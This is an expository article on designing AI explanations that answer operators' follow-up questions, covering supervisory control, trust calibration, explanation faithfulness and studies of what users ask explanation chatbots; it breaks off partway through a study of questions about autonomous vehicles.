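# Interactive explanation for operators: designing AI explanations that answer follow-up questions

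## What operators supervise and what explanations tell them

Interactive explanation for operators is a field of research and design that deals with automated systems that can answer operators' initial and follow-up questions about what the systems are doing. It draws on human factors engineering, which studies how people and equipment work together, and on explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable. The operators supervise autopilots, power plants, air traffic, or robots in places that people cannot easily reach. They no longer do the work by hand, but they must still step in when the automation goes wrong.

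Suppose an operator is following an underwater vehicle as a track on a map, and the vehicle starts to spiral upwards. It may be surfacing to fix its position, which it has to do now and then because GPS signals do not carry through water. It may be climbing to a depth that its plan sets for safe transit, or it may have a fault. The track can look much the same in all these cases, and the operator has to decide whether to leave the vehicle alone or call off the mission. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes a chat window beside such a map. In its example, a user asks why the vehicle is spiralling up and gets two possible reasons, a GPS fix and a move to a safe depth of 5 metres, each with medium confidence. The user asks again later and gets only the GPS fix, with high confidence. Neither answer covers a fault, which an operator would want to rule out first.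 The user has to ask about faults separately, and *MIRIAM* (2018), which describes the same interface, lists hardware fault diagnosis among the things a user can ask about.

### Supervisory control

Engineers call this work supervisory control. A person sets goals for an automated system, watches it act and intervenes when needed. Undersea vehicles were an early case, and Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control them from a distance, with particular attention to the supervision of semiautonomous ones. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a February 1983 US National Research Council workshop, give a strict definition and a looser one. Under the strict definition, one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time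 and receive information from it. The computer itself closes a control loop through sensors, effectors and the environment, which means it measures the result of an action and corrects it without waiting for the person. The looser definition also includes a computer that only condenses data for a display, or turns a command into detailed actions without immediate feedback. The name comes from the supervision of staff, who turn general directives into detailed work and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button.

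The operator's work is a cycle of five tasks. For the underwater vehicle, planning means choosing the area to survey and the order of work, and instructing means loading that plan into the computer. Monitoring means watching the track and making small adjustments. Intervening means interrupting automatic operation to abort the dive or steer by hand. Learning means using what happened on the mission to plan the next one better. Monitoring and adjusting affect each other quickly, but what the operator learns may not affect a plan until much later.

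This list of five omits a step between monitoring and intervening. In *Automation*, a short undated statement, Sheridan adds "diagnosing" there, which is where an operator most plainly needs an explanation. Someone who sees a spiral has monitored successfully but still doesn't know whether to intervene. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* describes the same sequence, in which the operator has to estimate the state of the system before judging whether it needs human help.

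The idea that an operator might get this help by asking questions is about as old as the theory. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, drew two separate channels between the operator and the machine, one for sending commands and receiving measurements, and another for asking a decision aid questions and receiving answers or advice. At that time, such aids were used for unhurried decisions such as medical diagnosis and geological prospecting. Engineers were only planning to put them into nuclear power plants, where decisions are urgent and lives are at risk.

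### Why supervision is hard

An operator of a reliable system has little to do for long stretches, then suddenly has a great deal to understand. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983, and Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argues that her account still holds. Automation lowers manual workload much of the time but often raises cognitive workload, the demand on a person's attention and mental capacity, at critical moments. Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022), in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, also describe poor vigilance, complacency and sudden peaks of workload in air traffic control.

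Researchers describe an operator in this position as "out of the loop". Endsley calls the wider problem the automation conundrum: the more functions a system automates, and the more reliably it does so, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. She cites a count of 26 accidents at major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing. The count shows that trained professionals can fail to work out what their own aircraft is doing, even with displays in front of them. It doesn't show whether automation made flying safer overall, because it leaves out the accidents that automation prevented.

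The division of labour makes this worse. Designers automate the situations they foresaw and keep the operator as a backup for the rest. Sheridan and Hennessy see the greatest potential for decision errors in these unanticipated, uncertain cases.

### Situation awareness and mental models

An out-of-the-loop operator lacks situation awareness. The standard definition, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) takes from Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them soon. An operator who notices that the vehicle's depth is decreasing and its heading is changing has reached level 1. Knowing that it is coming up for a GPS fix is level 2. Level 3 is expecting it to surface in a few minutes and then dive again, or to surface in the path of a ship. A map provides the information for level 1 well,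 while explanations mostly concern levels 2 and 3.

A person uses a mental model, an internal picture of how the system works, to get from perception to comprehension. It changes more slowly than situation awareness. The operator carries it from mission to mission and applies it to what the screen currently shows. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues separate functional understanding, of what the robot does, from structural understanding, of how it works. An operator may know that the vehicle surfaces before each survey but not which conditions in the software trigger it. Functional understanding is enough while the vehicle surfaces when expected, but the operator needs structural understanding to work out why it surfaced at some other time.

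An operator's mental model of a system can be wrong without the operator noticing. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that the operator's model, the designer's model and the computer's internal model may each differ from the actual system. They propose testing operators by asking them for the probability of each response the system might make to each action, then comparing the predictions with what happens. Many confident but wrong predictions suggest that the operator needs better information or training. Machine learning adds to the problem because, as Endsley points out, a learned system has no distinct rules for anyone to read. If the system keeps learning in use, an operator's mental model that was accurate last month may now be out of date without the operator knowing.

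Workload limits how much an explanation can help in the moment. The National Academies committee holds that people generally can't absorb extensive explanations when their workload is high. It believes operators in fast-moving situations will decide mainly from a transparency display, which continuously shows the system's state, reasons or expected outcomes without being asked. Explanations would then help later, by improving the operator's mental model. This is the committee's judgement, and how far it applies depends on the pace of the work. An operator may have time for a question or two while a vehicle climbs slowly, but a pilot has no time to ask any when the autopilot disconnects close to the ground.

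### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards the machine, and reliance is what a person does with it. An overloaded operator may rely even on a system they distrust because they have no time to do anything else. According to Sheridan and Hennessy, how trustworthy a system seems governs how people behave, whatever its actual merits. An operator who trusts a sound system too little will spend time checking its low-level functions or take back the task.

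The aim is appropriate reliance, which means that the operator follows the machine when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following the machine when it is wrong, and under-reliance is overriding it when it is right. A design that only raises trust tends to reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

Sheridan lists reliability, robustness, familiarity, understandability and "explication of intention" among the things that make up trust in a machine. An explanation may raise trust by making a system more understandable and spelling out its intention, without making the system more reliable. This creates a risk of over-reliance, and the National Academies committee cites research that found this risk even when explanations gave the person no meaningful new information.

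Sheridan's 1984 report treats this problem mathematically. It measures knowledge as a fall in entropy, the spread of a person's expectations over the possible states of the world. If the vehicle might be in any of sixteen equally likely states, the entropy is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. An operator who becomes certain of one state has gained 4 bits of knowledge in this sense, *whether or not that state is the true one*. Sheridan therefore adds a second quantity, calibration, which is how closely the person's expectations match the truth or another model of it. In the spiral case, two equally likely reasons amount to 1 bit of uncertainty, and an answer that names one of them removes that bit even if it names the wrong one. The operator feels more certain either way, but only better calibration improves decisions.

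### Kinds of explanation

Answers to an operator's questions take several forms, and each requires a different computation. The examples below are invented and all concern the vehicle.

**Feature attribution** scores how much each input to a model contributed to the output. For example, an operator might read, "The fault alarm came mostly from the rise in motor temperature and hardly at all from the battery voltage." This method suits models that turn a set of measurements into a classification or a number. It doesn't show what the operator could do about the result.

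**A counterfactual explanation** states what would have had to differ for the output to be different. *"With the battery above 30 per cent, the planner would have sent the vehicle on to the next survey area."*

For **a what-if result**, the operator names a change and the computer works out the consequence. For example, *"If you order a dive now, the vehicle will start the survey four minutes earlier, with a larger error in its position."* Sheridan and Hennessy described producing such results by running the computer's model of the system as a simulation, possibly faster than real time, from conditions that the operator specifies. The quality of the result is therefore limited by the quality of the simulation.

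**A rule or plan trace** lists the rules that fired, or the steps and goals that led to an action. *"The vehicle is surfacing because the plan requires a GPS fix before each survey, and a survey comes next."* MYCIN, an early expert system for medical diagnosis, explained its conclusions by retracing its chain of rules. The National Academies committee credits these traces with improving trust and insight, but reports the criticism that they rested on a narrow idea of what people consider a good explanation. A trace can also end in a constraint, which is often what people want to know when they ask why the machine is *not* doing something. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020) gives the example of an operator who can't send a robot to inspect an area because its battery is low or it has no camera.

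### Faithfulness and plausibility

Any of these explanations can be well made and still be false. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the system's output, and plausibility is how reasonable it seems to the person who receives it. Suppose a faulty depth sensor has triggered the climb. "The vehicle is coming up for a GPS fix" is then plausible but unfaithful, and it will lead the operator to expect a dive that never comes. "The vehicle is climbing because the depth reading jumped by 40 metres in one second" is faithful, but an operator who has never seen a sensor fail may find it hard to believe.

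People can judge an explanation's plausibility by reading it, but to judge its faithfulness, someone has to check it against the system. For example, if the GPS fix is really the reason for the spiral, cancelling the fix in a simulation of the vehicle's software should stop the climb.

The chat system in the opening case takes its explanations from an expert, not from the vehicle's software. The expert watched recordings of missions and said aloud why the vehicle was behaving as it did. The researchers turned that account into a decision tree, which the system checks against the current status and history of the mission. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues present this as an advantage because the method works for any kind of autonomy, and because an expert from the same group as the operators is likely to share their way of thinking. These are good reasons to expect plausible explanations, but they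 don't show that the tree matches the software. Mismatches may be rare for a vehicle that follows rules the expert knows well, but they are most likely after a fault or a software change, when operators also have the most reason to ask questions.

Sheridan's decision aid raises the same issue more generally, since it answers from its own internal model. The workshop report of the same year described a computer that would use one model both to control the process and to answer what-if questions. That model could still be wrong about the world, but the answers would at least come from the model that controls the process.

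### Whose questions these are

Developers, auditors, people affected by decisions, and operators want explanations of automated systems for different reasons. A developer wants to find and fix errors, has days to do it, and can examine thousands of cases and the inside of the model. An auditor checks whether a system meets a rule or standard and needs records that will withstand later scrutiny. A person affected by a decision, such as an applicant refused a loan, wants to know whether the decision was justified and how to contest it or get a different result. An operator is dealing with one case that is still in progress and has the authority to change its outcome.

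Techniques made for one of these groups often work badly for another. Endsley considers much of the work on explainable AI to have been more useful to developers than to end users. For example, a user given a heatmap of the features a model used has to work out from many cases how the system will behave in the next one.

What an operator needs depends on the decision. Sheridan and Hennessy trace an inappropriate action to one of three causes: the operator overlooked a possible action, misunderstood the state of the system or the effect of intervening, or misjudged which goals mattered. Better diagnostic information helps an operator who misunderstands the system's state, but not one who knows what is happening and can't tell whether finishing a survey is worth the risk to the vehicle.

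Operators also occasionally need the kind of explanation that seems meant for developers. The workshop report mentions a 1982 proposal to give operators on-the-spot access to designers' reasons for building equipment or procedures as they did. In an emergency, those reasons may determine whether it is acceptable to depart from a procedure or bypass an interlock, a device that blocks unsafe actions. At the time, operators in such situations often had to consult the designers.

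## Why one explanation is rarely enough

An operator who phones a designer about a puzzling alarm can say "no, that's not what I meant" and get a different answer. A one-shot explanation is a single fixed answer that the person cannot question, so it has to be right the first time. The case for interactive explanation is that first answers often miss what the person wanted to know, and better wording can't fix this. A why-question leaves part of its meaning unsaid, and whoever answers can't know that part in advance, or what the listener already believes. The listener's reaction to the first answer reveals some of both, so the second can be better chosen.

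### The unstated contrast

When an operator asks why the underwater vehicle has surfaced, the right answer depends on what prompted the question. If she wonders why it didn't continue the survey, the answer is that the plan requires a GPS fix. If she expected it to surface twenty minutes later, the answer is that its position error grew faster than usual. If she is worried because it surfaced in a shipping lane, the answer may be that the planner has no data on shipping. All three answers can be true at once, and she could ask for any of them in the same words.

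*A conversational model of causal explanation*, by the psychologist Denis Hilton (1991), argues that every why-question is contrastive because it has an implicit "rather than", even when nobody states the alternative. People answer it by comparing the event with a case in which it did not happen. Whatever differs between the two cases counts as the explanation, and whatever they share is background. One example is why the United States dropped the atomic bomb on Japan. If the alternative is defeating Japan by conventional means, the usual answer is the number of people who would have died that way. If the alternative is bombing North Korea in 1951, the answer might be that in 1945 the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear from Japan's allies. The bombing also depended on the United States and Japan being at war, but that is background in the first comparison because it is true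 in both cases.

Hilton adds that explanations follow the ordinary rules of conversation, so they should be true, informative, relevant and clear. An answer that names a shared factor, such as "The vehicle surfaced because its motor was running", is true but irrelevant.

There is better evidence for the comparison than for the hidden contrast. In the experiments that Hilton reviews, people read, for example, that Paul helped Linda, that hardly anyone else helps her and that Paul helps almost everyone, and then chose a cause. They mostly chose whatever made the difference. But the researchers had supplied the comparison cases, and an operator's question usually doesn't include them.

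### Why a better first guess is not enough

Early expert systems avoided the ambiguity by fixing what a question meant. *Explanation and dialogue* (Gilbert, 1989) recounts that MYCIN and its successors took "How?" to mean "how did you reach this conclusion?" and "Why?" to mean "why are you asking me that?". The answers were repetitive, often too detailed, and did not account for what the user knew. A 1980 system called BLAH left out whatever it assumed the user already knew. Later systems kept a user model, a stored description of the person's knowledge and goals, and used it to pick the best answer for that person in one go.

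Moore and Paris (1992), in *Exploiting user feedback to compensate for the unreliability of user models*, object that tailoring an explanation to the user only works if the user model is detailed and correct. Writing a model by hand for each user takes too long and is prone to error, and they cite doubts that a program could acquire one by itself. Gilbert similarly argues that cruder models, which sort people into types such as "naive" and "expert", are too coarse for tailoring an explanation to one person. A typical session gives the computer so little information about the user that it can only choose between a few broad types.

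Human experts lack such a model too. Moore and Paris give a conversation between a teacher and a student who is writing a calculator program. The program has to store arithmetic operators and their precedence, the order in which to apply them. The teacher suggests coding "plus" as 1 and "minus" as 2. The student asks whether they aren't both 1, which shows that he has mistaken the codes for precedence values, so the teacher can correct that mistake. A moment later the student says only "Oh... uh...", which gives the teacher almost no information, and the teacher tries another method. If the teacher had known the student's beliefs beforehand, the first answer would have included the correction. Social skill may not make up for this lack of knowledge either. *Attribution in conversational context* reports experiments on how shared knowledge affects explanations. People who closely watch how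 they come across were no more likely than others, and possibly less likely, to fit an explanation to what the enquirer knew.

Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, built a system that works more like a teacher. It treats an explanation as a plan with a goal, such as persuading the user to change a line of code. It chooses a strategy and breaks the goal into smaller goals until each one can become a sentence. The system stores the plan, including its assumptions about what the user knows. When the user asks a follow-up question or just types "Huh?", it searches the plan for a goal that may have failed or an assumption that may have been wrong, then explains the point in another way.

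*Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) gives the example of a program that advises people on their code. The program recommends replacing one Lisp command with another because the new one can assign a value to any "generalized variable". Its user model shows that this user doesn't know the term, so it adds a definition. If the model had wrongly listed the term as known, the program would have left out the definition and the user would probably have asked for it. The stored plan for the explanation would then show which assumption to correct.

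The same paper lists what such a system needs. It must have several ways of answering each question, because someone who didn't understand an answer gains little from hearing it again. It must take its earlier answers into account, and its designers must be able to add kinds of questions they did not foresee. Its explanations must come from the knowledge the program uses to solve problems, because prewritten text stops matching the program as it changes. The chat system for underwater vehicles, whose explanations come from an expert's account, doesn't meet this last requirement.

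### Explanation as a joint activity

In 1989, Gilbert described explanation as something that user and system negotiate. The idea reached explainable AI researchers largely through Tim Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017, published in a journal in 2019). Miller separates three things that people call explanation: the cognitive process of working out causes, the product of that process, and the social process of passing the knowledge to someone else. A heatmap or a list of feature scores is a product, and a program can generate a correct one without passing the knowledge on to the user.

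Miller also describes explanations as selective, because people pick a few causes from the many that contributed. What to leave out depends on the listener, which is another reason an explainer needs to know who is asking. His account has spread well beyond computing. For example, *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) adopts it for experiments with models that interpret artworks.

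Unlike Moore and Paris, who mostly treat the question as settled and the listener's knowledge as the unknown, Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2021) hold in *Explanation as a Social Practice* that the question itself takes shape during the exchange. In their example, an algorithm suggests an unusual combination of training courses to a jobseeker. The jobseeker may want a justification to challenge the advice, or may want to know what to do next, and may only find out which after learning something about the profession. Similarly, an operator might ask why the vehicle's position was so uncertain, but only after learning that it surfaced for a GPS fix.

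Their framework has three terms. C(t) is what the listener understands at time t, and G(t) is what the listener needs to understand. The explainer cannot observe C(t), so he estimates it from the listener's questions, hesitations and actions. He compares this estimate, M(t), with G(t) and chooses his next turn to reduce the difference. All three terms change during the conversation, but a one-shot explanation fixes M and G at the start. Personalising it only improves the initial estimate.

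This is a research framework and not yet a method. Rohlfing and colleagues list as open questions how an explainer would infer M, compute the difference and revise G. They cite an experiment by Clark and Krych in which pairs of people who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. The result supports the claim that reactions carry useful information, but the task was not explanation, and Rohlfing and colleagues say that researchers still need to check whether such findings apply to it.

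### What practitioners wanted

People who work with explanations say they want to question them. Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, interviewed 26 practitioners for half an hour each. Fourteen were doctors who also do research and use models for diagnosis, and twelve were policy researchers who study models for financial decisions such as loans. All already used feature attributions in their work. Twenty-four raised the idea of dialogue without prompting, and 25 wanted it in the end. Twenty-five also disliked being unable to converse with an explanation, and one called it "extremely frustrating" to get a single explanation and not be able to follow it up.

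They were almost as unhappy about having no way to tell how accurate an explanation was, a problem that conversation alone doesn't fix. Twenty-four disliked this, and the same number wanted the dialogue to include accuracy information. Twenty-one wanted answers in real time, which common attribution methods make difficult because they query the model many times for each explanation.

The interviews record the practitioners' preferences about a tool that most of them had never used. None of them was supervising a system that kept running while they typed.

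### An experiment with a human behind the screen

In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) tested whether conversation helps people use an explanation better. They recruited 120 students and staff at a university in Singapore: 55 from the humanities and social sciences, 26 from science, 23 from business and 16 from engineering. None had taken part in research on explainable AI.

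Each participant saw five images. For each one, three image classifiers had given the same label, and the participant had to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new images. The classifiers were correct on 84.1, 71.6 and 56.5 per cent of test images, but participants didn't see those figures and had only feature attributions for each classifier's label. In one example, the best classifier recognised a Siamese cat from its head and body, and a weaker one relied partly on the background. Some participants saw LIME attributions, which outline the influential regions of an image, and others saw Grad-CAM attributions, which overlay a heatmap.

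After this test and a questionnaire, half of the participants spent about 15 minutes in a text chat about one further example. They believed they were talking to an AI system, but a human expert typed the answers. The control group spent 15 minutes reading the same kind of explanation on their own. Everyone then repeated the test and the questionnaire, which used a seven-point scale.

| Mean before → after | LIME, conversation | LIME, reading | Grad-CAM, conversation | Grad-CAM, reading |
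|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 38% → 53% | 37% → 40% | 82% → 92% | 81% → 79% |
| Self-rated understanding | 4.03 → 5.30 | 4.57 → 4.60 | 4.17 → 5.43 | 4.07 → 4.40 |
| Usefulness | 5.09 → 5.92 | 5.67 → 5.33 | 5.49 → 6.12 | 5.58 → 5.46 |
| Ease of use | 4.48 → 5.28 | 4.87 → 4.48 | 4.71 → 5.58 | 4.36 → 4.70 |
| Intention to use | 5.25 → 5.83 | 5.73 → 5.27 | 5.52 → 6.08 | 5.45 → 5.33 |
| Trust in the explanation | 4.15 → 4.92 | 4.37 → 4.36 | 4.40 → 5.19 | 4.22 → 4.42 |

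Conversation raised correct choices by 12 percentage points more than reading did, or about 0.6 of an image in a five-image test, with either kind of attribution. Self-rated understanding rose by about 1.3 points on the seven-point scale. The LIME conversation group started below its control group on every questionnaire measure, so some of its gain may be regression to the mean, but the Grad-CAM group did not start at this disadvantage and gained about as much. Several of the reported p-values don't match their test statistics. For example, the paper reports p < 0.001 for an F of 4.08, which here corresponds to a p-value of about 0.046. The main comparison, on correct choices, is significant either way.

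Participants asked 397 questions in the 60 conversations, between six and seven each:

- 95 about basic concepts of explanation methods
- 91 about how those methods work
- 85 about basic concepts in machine learning
- 68 about the uses, performance and limits of machine learning models
- 42 that called for a different explanation, such as what the classifier would do with an image containing both fish and people
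- 16 about reading the diagram, for example what its colours meant

The experts often failed to foresee what people would ask. Several participants took the heatmap literally and thought the classifier recognised animals by body heat. One asked how the system could measure heat in a photograph. Others thought LIME was part of the classifier. A writer can't address these beliefs in a first explanation without having met them before, but a single question was enough to reveal them.

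It is harder to say how much of the benefit came from the conversation itself, because the chat group received new information while the control group mostly reread what it had. A page of answers to common questions, including a note that the colours don't show temperature, might have helped nearly as much. Testing this would have required a third group that read such a page. The answers also came from human experts, so the results show how good dialogue can help people new to the subject, but not how much a machine would help them.

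Trust rose along with understanding, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the extra trust was deserved. They chose images on which the more accurate classifier also had the more sensible explanation. If the explanations had been misleading, the same friendly conversation could have led to over-reliance.

### Objections to dialogue

If the first answer meets the listener's real question with probability *p*, and a follow-up corrects a first answer that missed it with probability *r*, then one round of follow-up raises the chance of success from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. If *p* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.5, success rises from 60 to 80 per cent. If *p* is 0.95, the same follow-up adds only 2.5 percentage points.

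A well-chosen display can raise *p* that far for routine questions. Zhang and colleagues' figures support this objection. Before any conversation, participants with Grad-CAM chose correctly 82 per cent of the time and those with LIME 38 per cent, barely better than guessing among three options. The choice of display made a difference of 44 percentage points, compared with 12 for conversation. Participants who had LIME and could question a human expert still did much worse than those who had only looked at Grad-CAM. A designer with a poor display should therefore improve it before adding a chat window. But operators are there to handle cases that nobody foresaw, and a display answers only the questions its designer foresaw.

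Asking also takes time, and fifteen minutes of chat is out of the question while a fault develops.

The most serious objection is that people may not ask, or may not know what to ask, which makes *r* small. Gilbert reports that explanations are common in conversations between people but rare when people use computers, even when a hidden human plays the computer. He suggests that users didn't expect a helpful answer, found the situation strange, or had learned that the explanations were poor. Everyday use of chatbots has presumably weakened the first two reasons. Participants in the Singapore experiment asked plenty of questions, though they had been given a chat window for that purpose and had no other task.

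Moore and Swartout tried to make it easier to ask questions. In *Pointing* (1990), they let users point to the part of an explanation they wanted to ask about instead of describing it. *Generating Interactive Explanations* describes a system that users can interrupt mid-explanation and that then resumes where it left off. Both help users who know that something is unclear.

Neither helps a person who is satisfied with a wrong answer. Gilbert argues that people mostly want an explanation when something surprises them, and that they first try to explain it to themselves. They ask the system only if that fails. An operator who sees the spiral and decides it must be another GPS fix has no reason to ask anything, even if the depth sensor has failed. In that case the system has to explain the spiral without being asked.

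### Timing, tone and history

In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) argue that timing, tone, persona and conversation history are part of an explanation, along with its content, because they affect how people understand it and whether they act on it. This is a position paper, which they call a "provocation". It reports no experiment of its own, and its three scenarios are composites that draw on earlier studies.

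In one example, a 72-year-old woman asks a health app what it has flagged as a concern. The app replies with her average blood pressure and a medication adherence score. Both are correct, but she reads the reply twice, is confused, and doesn't mention it to her doctor. In another example, a tutoring system gives a student the same correct explanation of an algebra problem three times because it doesn't detect that she is misreading which term to isolate.

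The tutoring case is the failure that Moore and Paris tried to prevent with their 1991 design, and the claim about history is well founded. The claims about tone and persona are still conjecture. Mathur and Desai themselves ask whether people would understand the same facts differently, or challenge them less, if a warm or an authoritative agent presented them. An operator's willingness to challenge an explanation matters most, and an agreeable manner could reduce it.

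Their third scenario shows how using the history can mislead. A man asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination, and it replies that he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. The answer fits everything he has said, and he is satisfied. But he cannot tell whether those remarks affected the recommendation or whether the assistant used them afterwards to justify it.

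## Finding out what operators will ask

An explanation system can answer only the questions its designers prepared it for. Designers can't work out those questions from the software alone, because an operator's question depends on what she sees on the screen, what she expected to see and what she has to decide. The best way for designers to collect questions is to be present when they arise. Serious faults are too rare to wait for, so designers have to replay old ones.

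### Replaying incidents

The designers first choose recordings of incidents and near-misses. They add a few uneventful stretches so that operators don't look for a fault in every recording.

An operator then watches each recording on her usual displays, at normal speed, without learning how it ended. She says every question aloud as it occurs to her, and an analyst writes down her exact words and the time. The analyst pauses the recording and asks what prompted the question and how the answer would change what she does. Someone who knows the system then answers the question, because the answer often leads to another.

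Afterwards, two people sort the questions independently and compare results. They count how many operators asked each question and in how many incidents it came up, since a raw total would give one talkative operator too much influence. These counts aren't enough to set priorities, because a question asked once whose answer determined whether to abandon a vehicle matters more than one asked in every session that affected no decision.

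In an invented incident, the underwater vehicle breaks off a survey at 60 metres and climbs at 12 metres a minute while a cargo ship approaches. The operator can order it to hold at 20 metres, safely below the ship. The vehicle will reach that depth in 3 minutes 20 seconds, and the order takes 20 seconds to reach it through the water, so she has 3 minutes to decide.

| Asked at | Question | Decision it serves | Data needed | Time available |
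|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:20 | Why is it coming up now? | Leave it alone or intervene | Plan step, active faults, position error | 2 min 40 s |
| 0:50 | Is the depth reading right? | Believe the track or suspect the sensor | Both pressure sensors, motor and pitch commands | 2 min 10 s |
| 1:20 | Will it surface near the ship? | Let it surface or hold it at 20 metres | Predicted path, ship's position and speed | 1 min 40 s |
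| 2:00 | If I hold it there, will it get lost? | Hold it or steer it away by hand | Growth of position error, battery charge | 1 min |
| After the dive | Has it done this before? | Whether to change the next plan | Logs of earlier missions | Until the next dive |

The first four questions share the same three minutes, so a long answer to the first leaves less time for the fourth. The table also shows that the vehicle's own software has no record of the ship, so a designer who started from the planner's data would probably have left the ship out.

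### Lists of common questions

Analysts can use published lists of questions to sort what operators ask and to find questions that a small group of operators didn't happen to ask. The best-known list for operators comes from airline cockpits: what is it doing now, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Writers on aviation trace it to Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher who observed flight crews when airlines first introduced automated flight control. A fuller version adds "how did I get here?"

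Wiener (1989) reported to NASA that pilots were generally enthusiastic about flying the new aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener writes that such cockpits demand a lot of planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives. The cockpit questions fit that work because they cover what the machine has done, is doing and will do, which is what someone monitoring it needs to know.

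Brian Lim and Anind Dey drew up another list in 2009 for context-aware applications, which are programs that act on what sensors detect about a person's situation. These are its main types, with examples for the vehicle:

- **What:** What depth is it at?
- **Why:** Why did it leave the survey?
- **Why not:** Why didn't it finish the line first?
- **What if:** What if I cancel the GPS fix?
- **How to:** How do I get it to stay down?

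This list covers interventions better than the cockpit one, since its "what if" and "how to" questions are about things the operator could do. But it has no "what next?" question, which an operator may want to ask without supposing any change.

Lim and Dey also ran an experiment with Daniel Avrahami in which more than 200 people studied examples of a system's behaviour along with different kinds of explanation. Answers to "why" led to better understanding and more trust. Understanding was lower with answers to "why not", though people still performed adequately. Designers therefore can't assume that every type of question deserves the same effort, or that the most common question has the most useful answer.

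Q. Vera Liao and colleagues later expanded the list into a question bank for people who design AI products. It adds questions about the data a model learned from, how accurate it is and what its output can be used for. It also includes questions about how much could change before the output would be different. These suit supervision well. For example, an operator might ask how much stronger the current could get before the vehicle would give up the survey.

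These lists mostly describe questions that can stand alone. *Mediators*, a position paper by Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller (2022), proposes categories for follow-up questions to a chat agent that explains a language model's classifications, such as whether a film review is positive. After a first answer, the user might change the input ("What if we removed this word?"), narrow the question to one phrase or sentence, change the foil (the alternative in a contrastive question), or ask for an explanation from a different method. The first three categories come from earlier work by Weld and Bansal, and Feldhus and colleagues regard the fourth as mainly for developers.

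Operators might need the fourth category too. An operator who doubts that the vehicle is surfacing for a GPS fix could reasonably ask what the raw sensor log shows. The categories came from reasoning about what users might want, not from records of real follow-up questions, and they leave out two questions that operators are likely to ask. One is "What do you mean?", which Moore and Paris designed their system to handle. The other is "Is that still true?", which never arises with a film review because the review doesn't change while the user asks about it.

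### Questions to a chatbot about the Titanic

Designers can also build a rough version of the system and record what people type into it. Kuźba and Biecek (2020), in *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, did this with dr_ant, a chatbot that answered questions about a model predicting a passenger's chance of surviving the sinking of the Titanic. Users could describe themselves as passengers or play a film character. The chatbot could show how much each feature contributed to a prediction and how the prediction would change if one feature changed. Users could type anything, whether or not the chatbot had an answer.

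Kuźba and Biecek collected more than 1,000 dialogues. They used an early batch to improve the chatbot's recognition of questions, then analysed a separate two-week sample. After removing irrelevant conversations and those with fewer than three user messages, they had 621 dialogues with 5,675 messages. The median dialogue had seven messages and the longest had 83. They grouped messages that differed only in wording and counted the dialogues in which each type of question appeared:

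| Type of question | Dialogues |
|---|---|
| Why? | 73 |
| What if? | 72 |
| What do you know about me? | 57 |
| Questions about the data, such as how many women survived | 54 |
| Which features matter? | 31 |
| How can I improve my chances? | 24 |
| Comparisons between groups, such as men and women | 22 |
| Who is most likely to survive? | 20 |
| Questions about the model itself, such as its accuracy | 14 |
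| Why do two passengers get different predictions? | 1 |

The most common question appeared in only about 12 per cent of dialogues. The counts for all the listed questions add up to 368, so at least 253 of the 621 dialogues contained none of them. Many users seem to have explored the model by entering different passengers and comparing the predictions, which Kuźba and Biecek also observed. An analyst who collects only sentences with question marks would miss this behaviour. The equivalent in a control room is an operator changing a setting to see what happens.

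Only one question was explicitly contrastive, but users also asked "why is my chance so low?", which implies a comparison with some higher chance, and followed up with questions such as "what about Jack?". Hilton's theory predicts this, since people leave the contrast unsaid. Analysts who sort questions by wording alone will therefore undercount contrastive ones. It helps to ask each operator what she expected instead.

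The ranking partly reflects the chatbot's design. It had charts ready for "why" and "what if", the two most common questions. The third, "What do you know about me?", was the only one that the interface suggested with a button. Kuźba and Biecek note that some users may have seen a demonstration of what the chatbot could do. People tend to ask what they think a system can answer, so the questions logged by a working system partly reflect what users were shown it could do. The questions the chatbot couldn't answer are more informative. For example, users asked about nationality, race and income, none of which the model used.

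Most of the users whom Kuźba and Biecek call "human operators" came from the data science community and were not operating anything. The passenger's data changed only when the user changed it, no decision depended on the answer, and there was no time pressure. A user who asks how to improve her chances is asking as someone affected by the model's decision, whereas an operator would want to know whether to believe the prediction and act on it. People also ask more questions out of curiosity about the technology when nothing is at stake, as Zhang and colleagues' participants did, mostly asking about machine learning and explanation methods.

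### Questions about an autonomous vehicle

In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) came closer to studying supervision by asking people to imagine riding in an autonomous vehicle. In their first study, 17 licensed drivers each watched six 30-second videos filmed through a windscreen. Two showed uneventful driving, two a near-crash and two a crash. After each video, participants could type questions to the vehicle. A hidden researcher answered them from expert notes on the scene, or said "I don't know" if the notes had no answer. This method, called a Wizard of Oz study, lets designers collect questions before they have built anything.

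The participants asked over 300 questions, which the researchers sorted into five groups:

- 23.9 per cent aimed at repairing trust after something had gone wrong, such as whether anyone was hurt or whether the vehicle had recorded the other car's number plate
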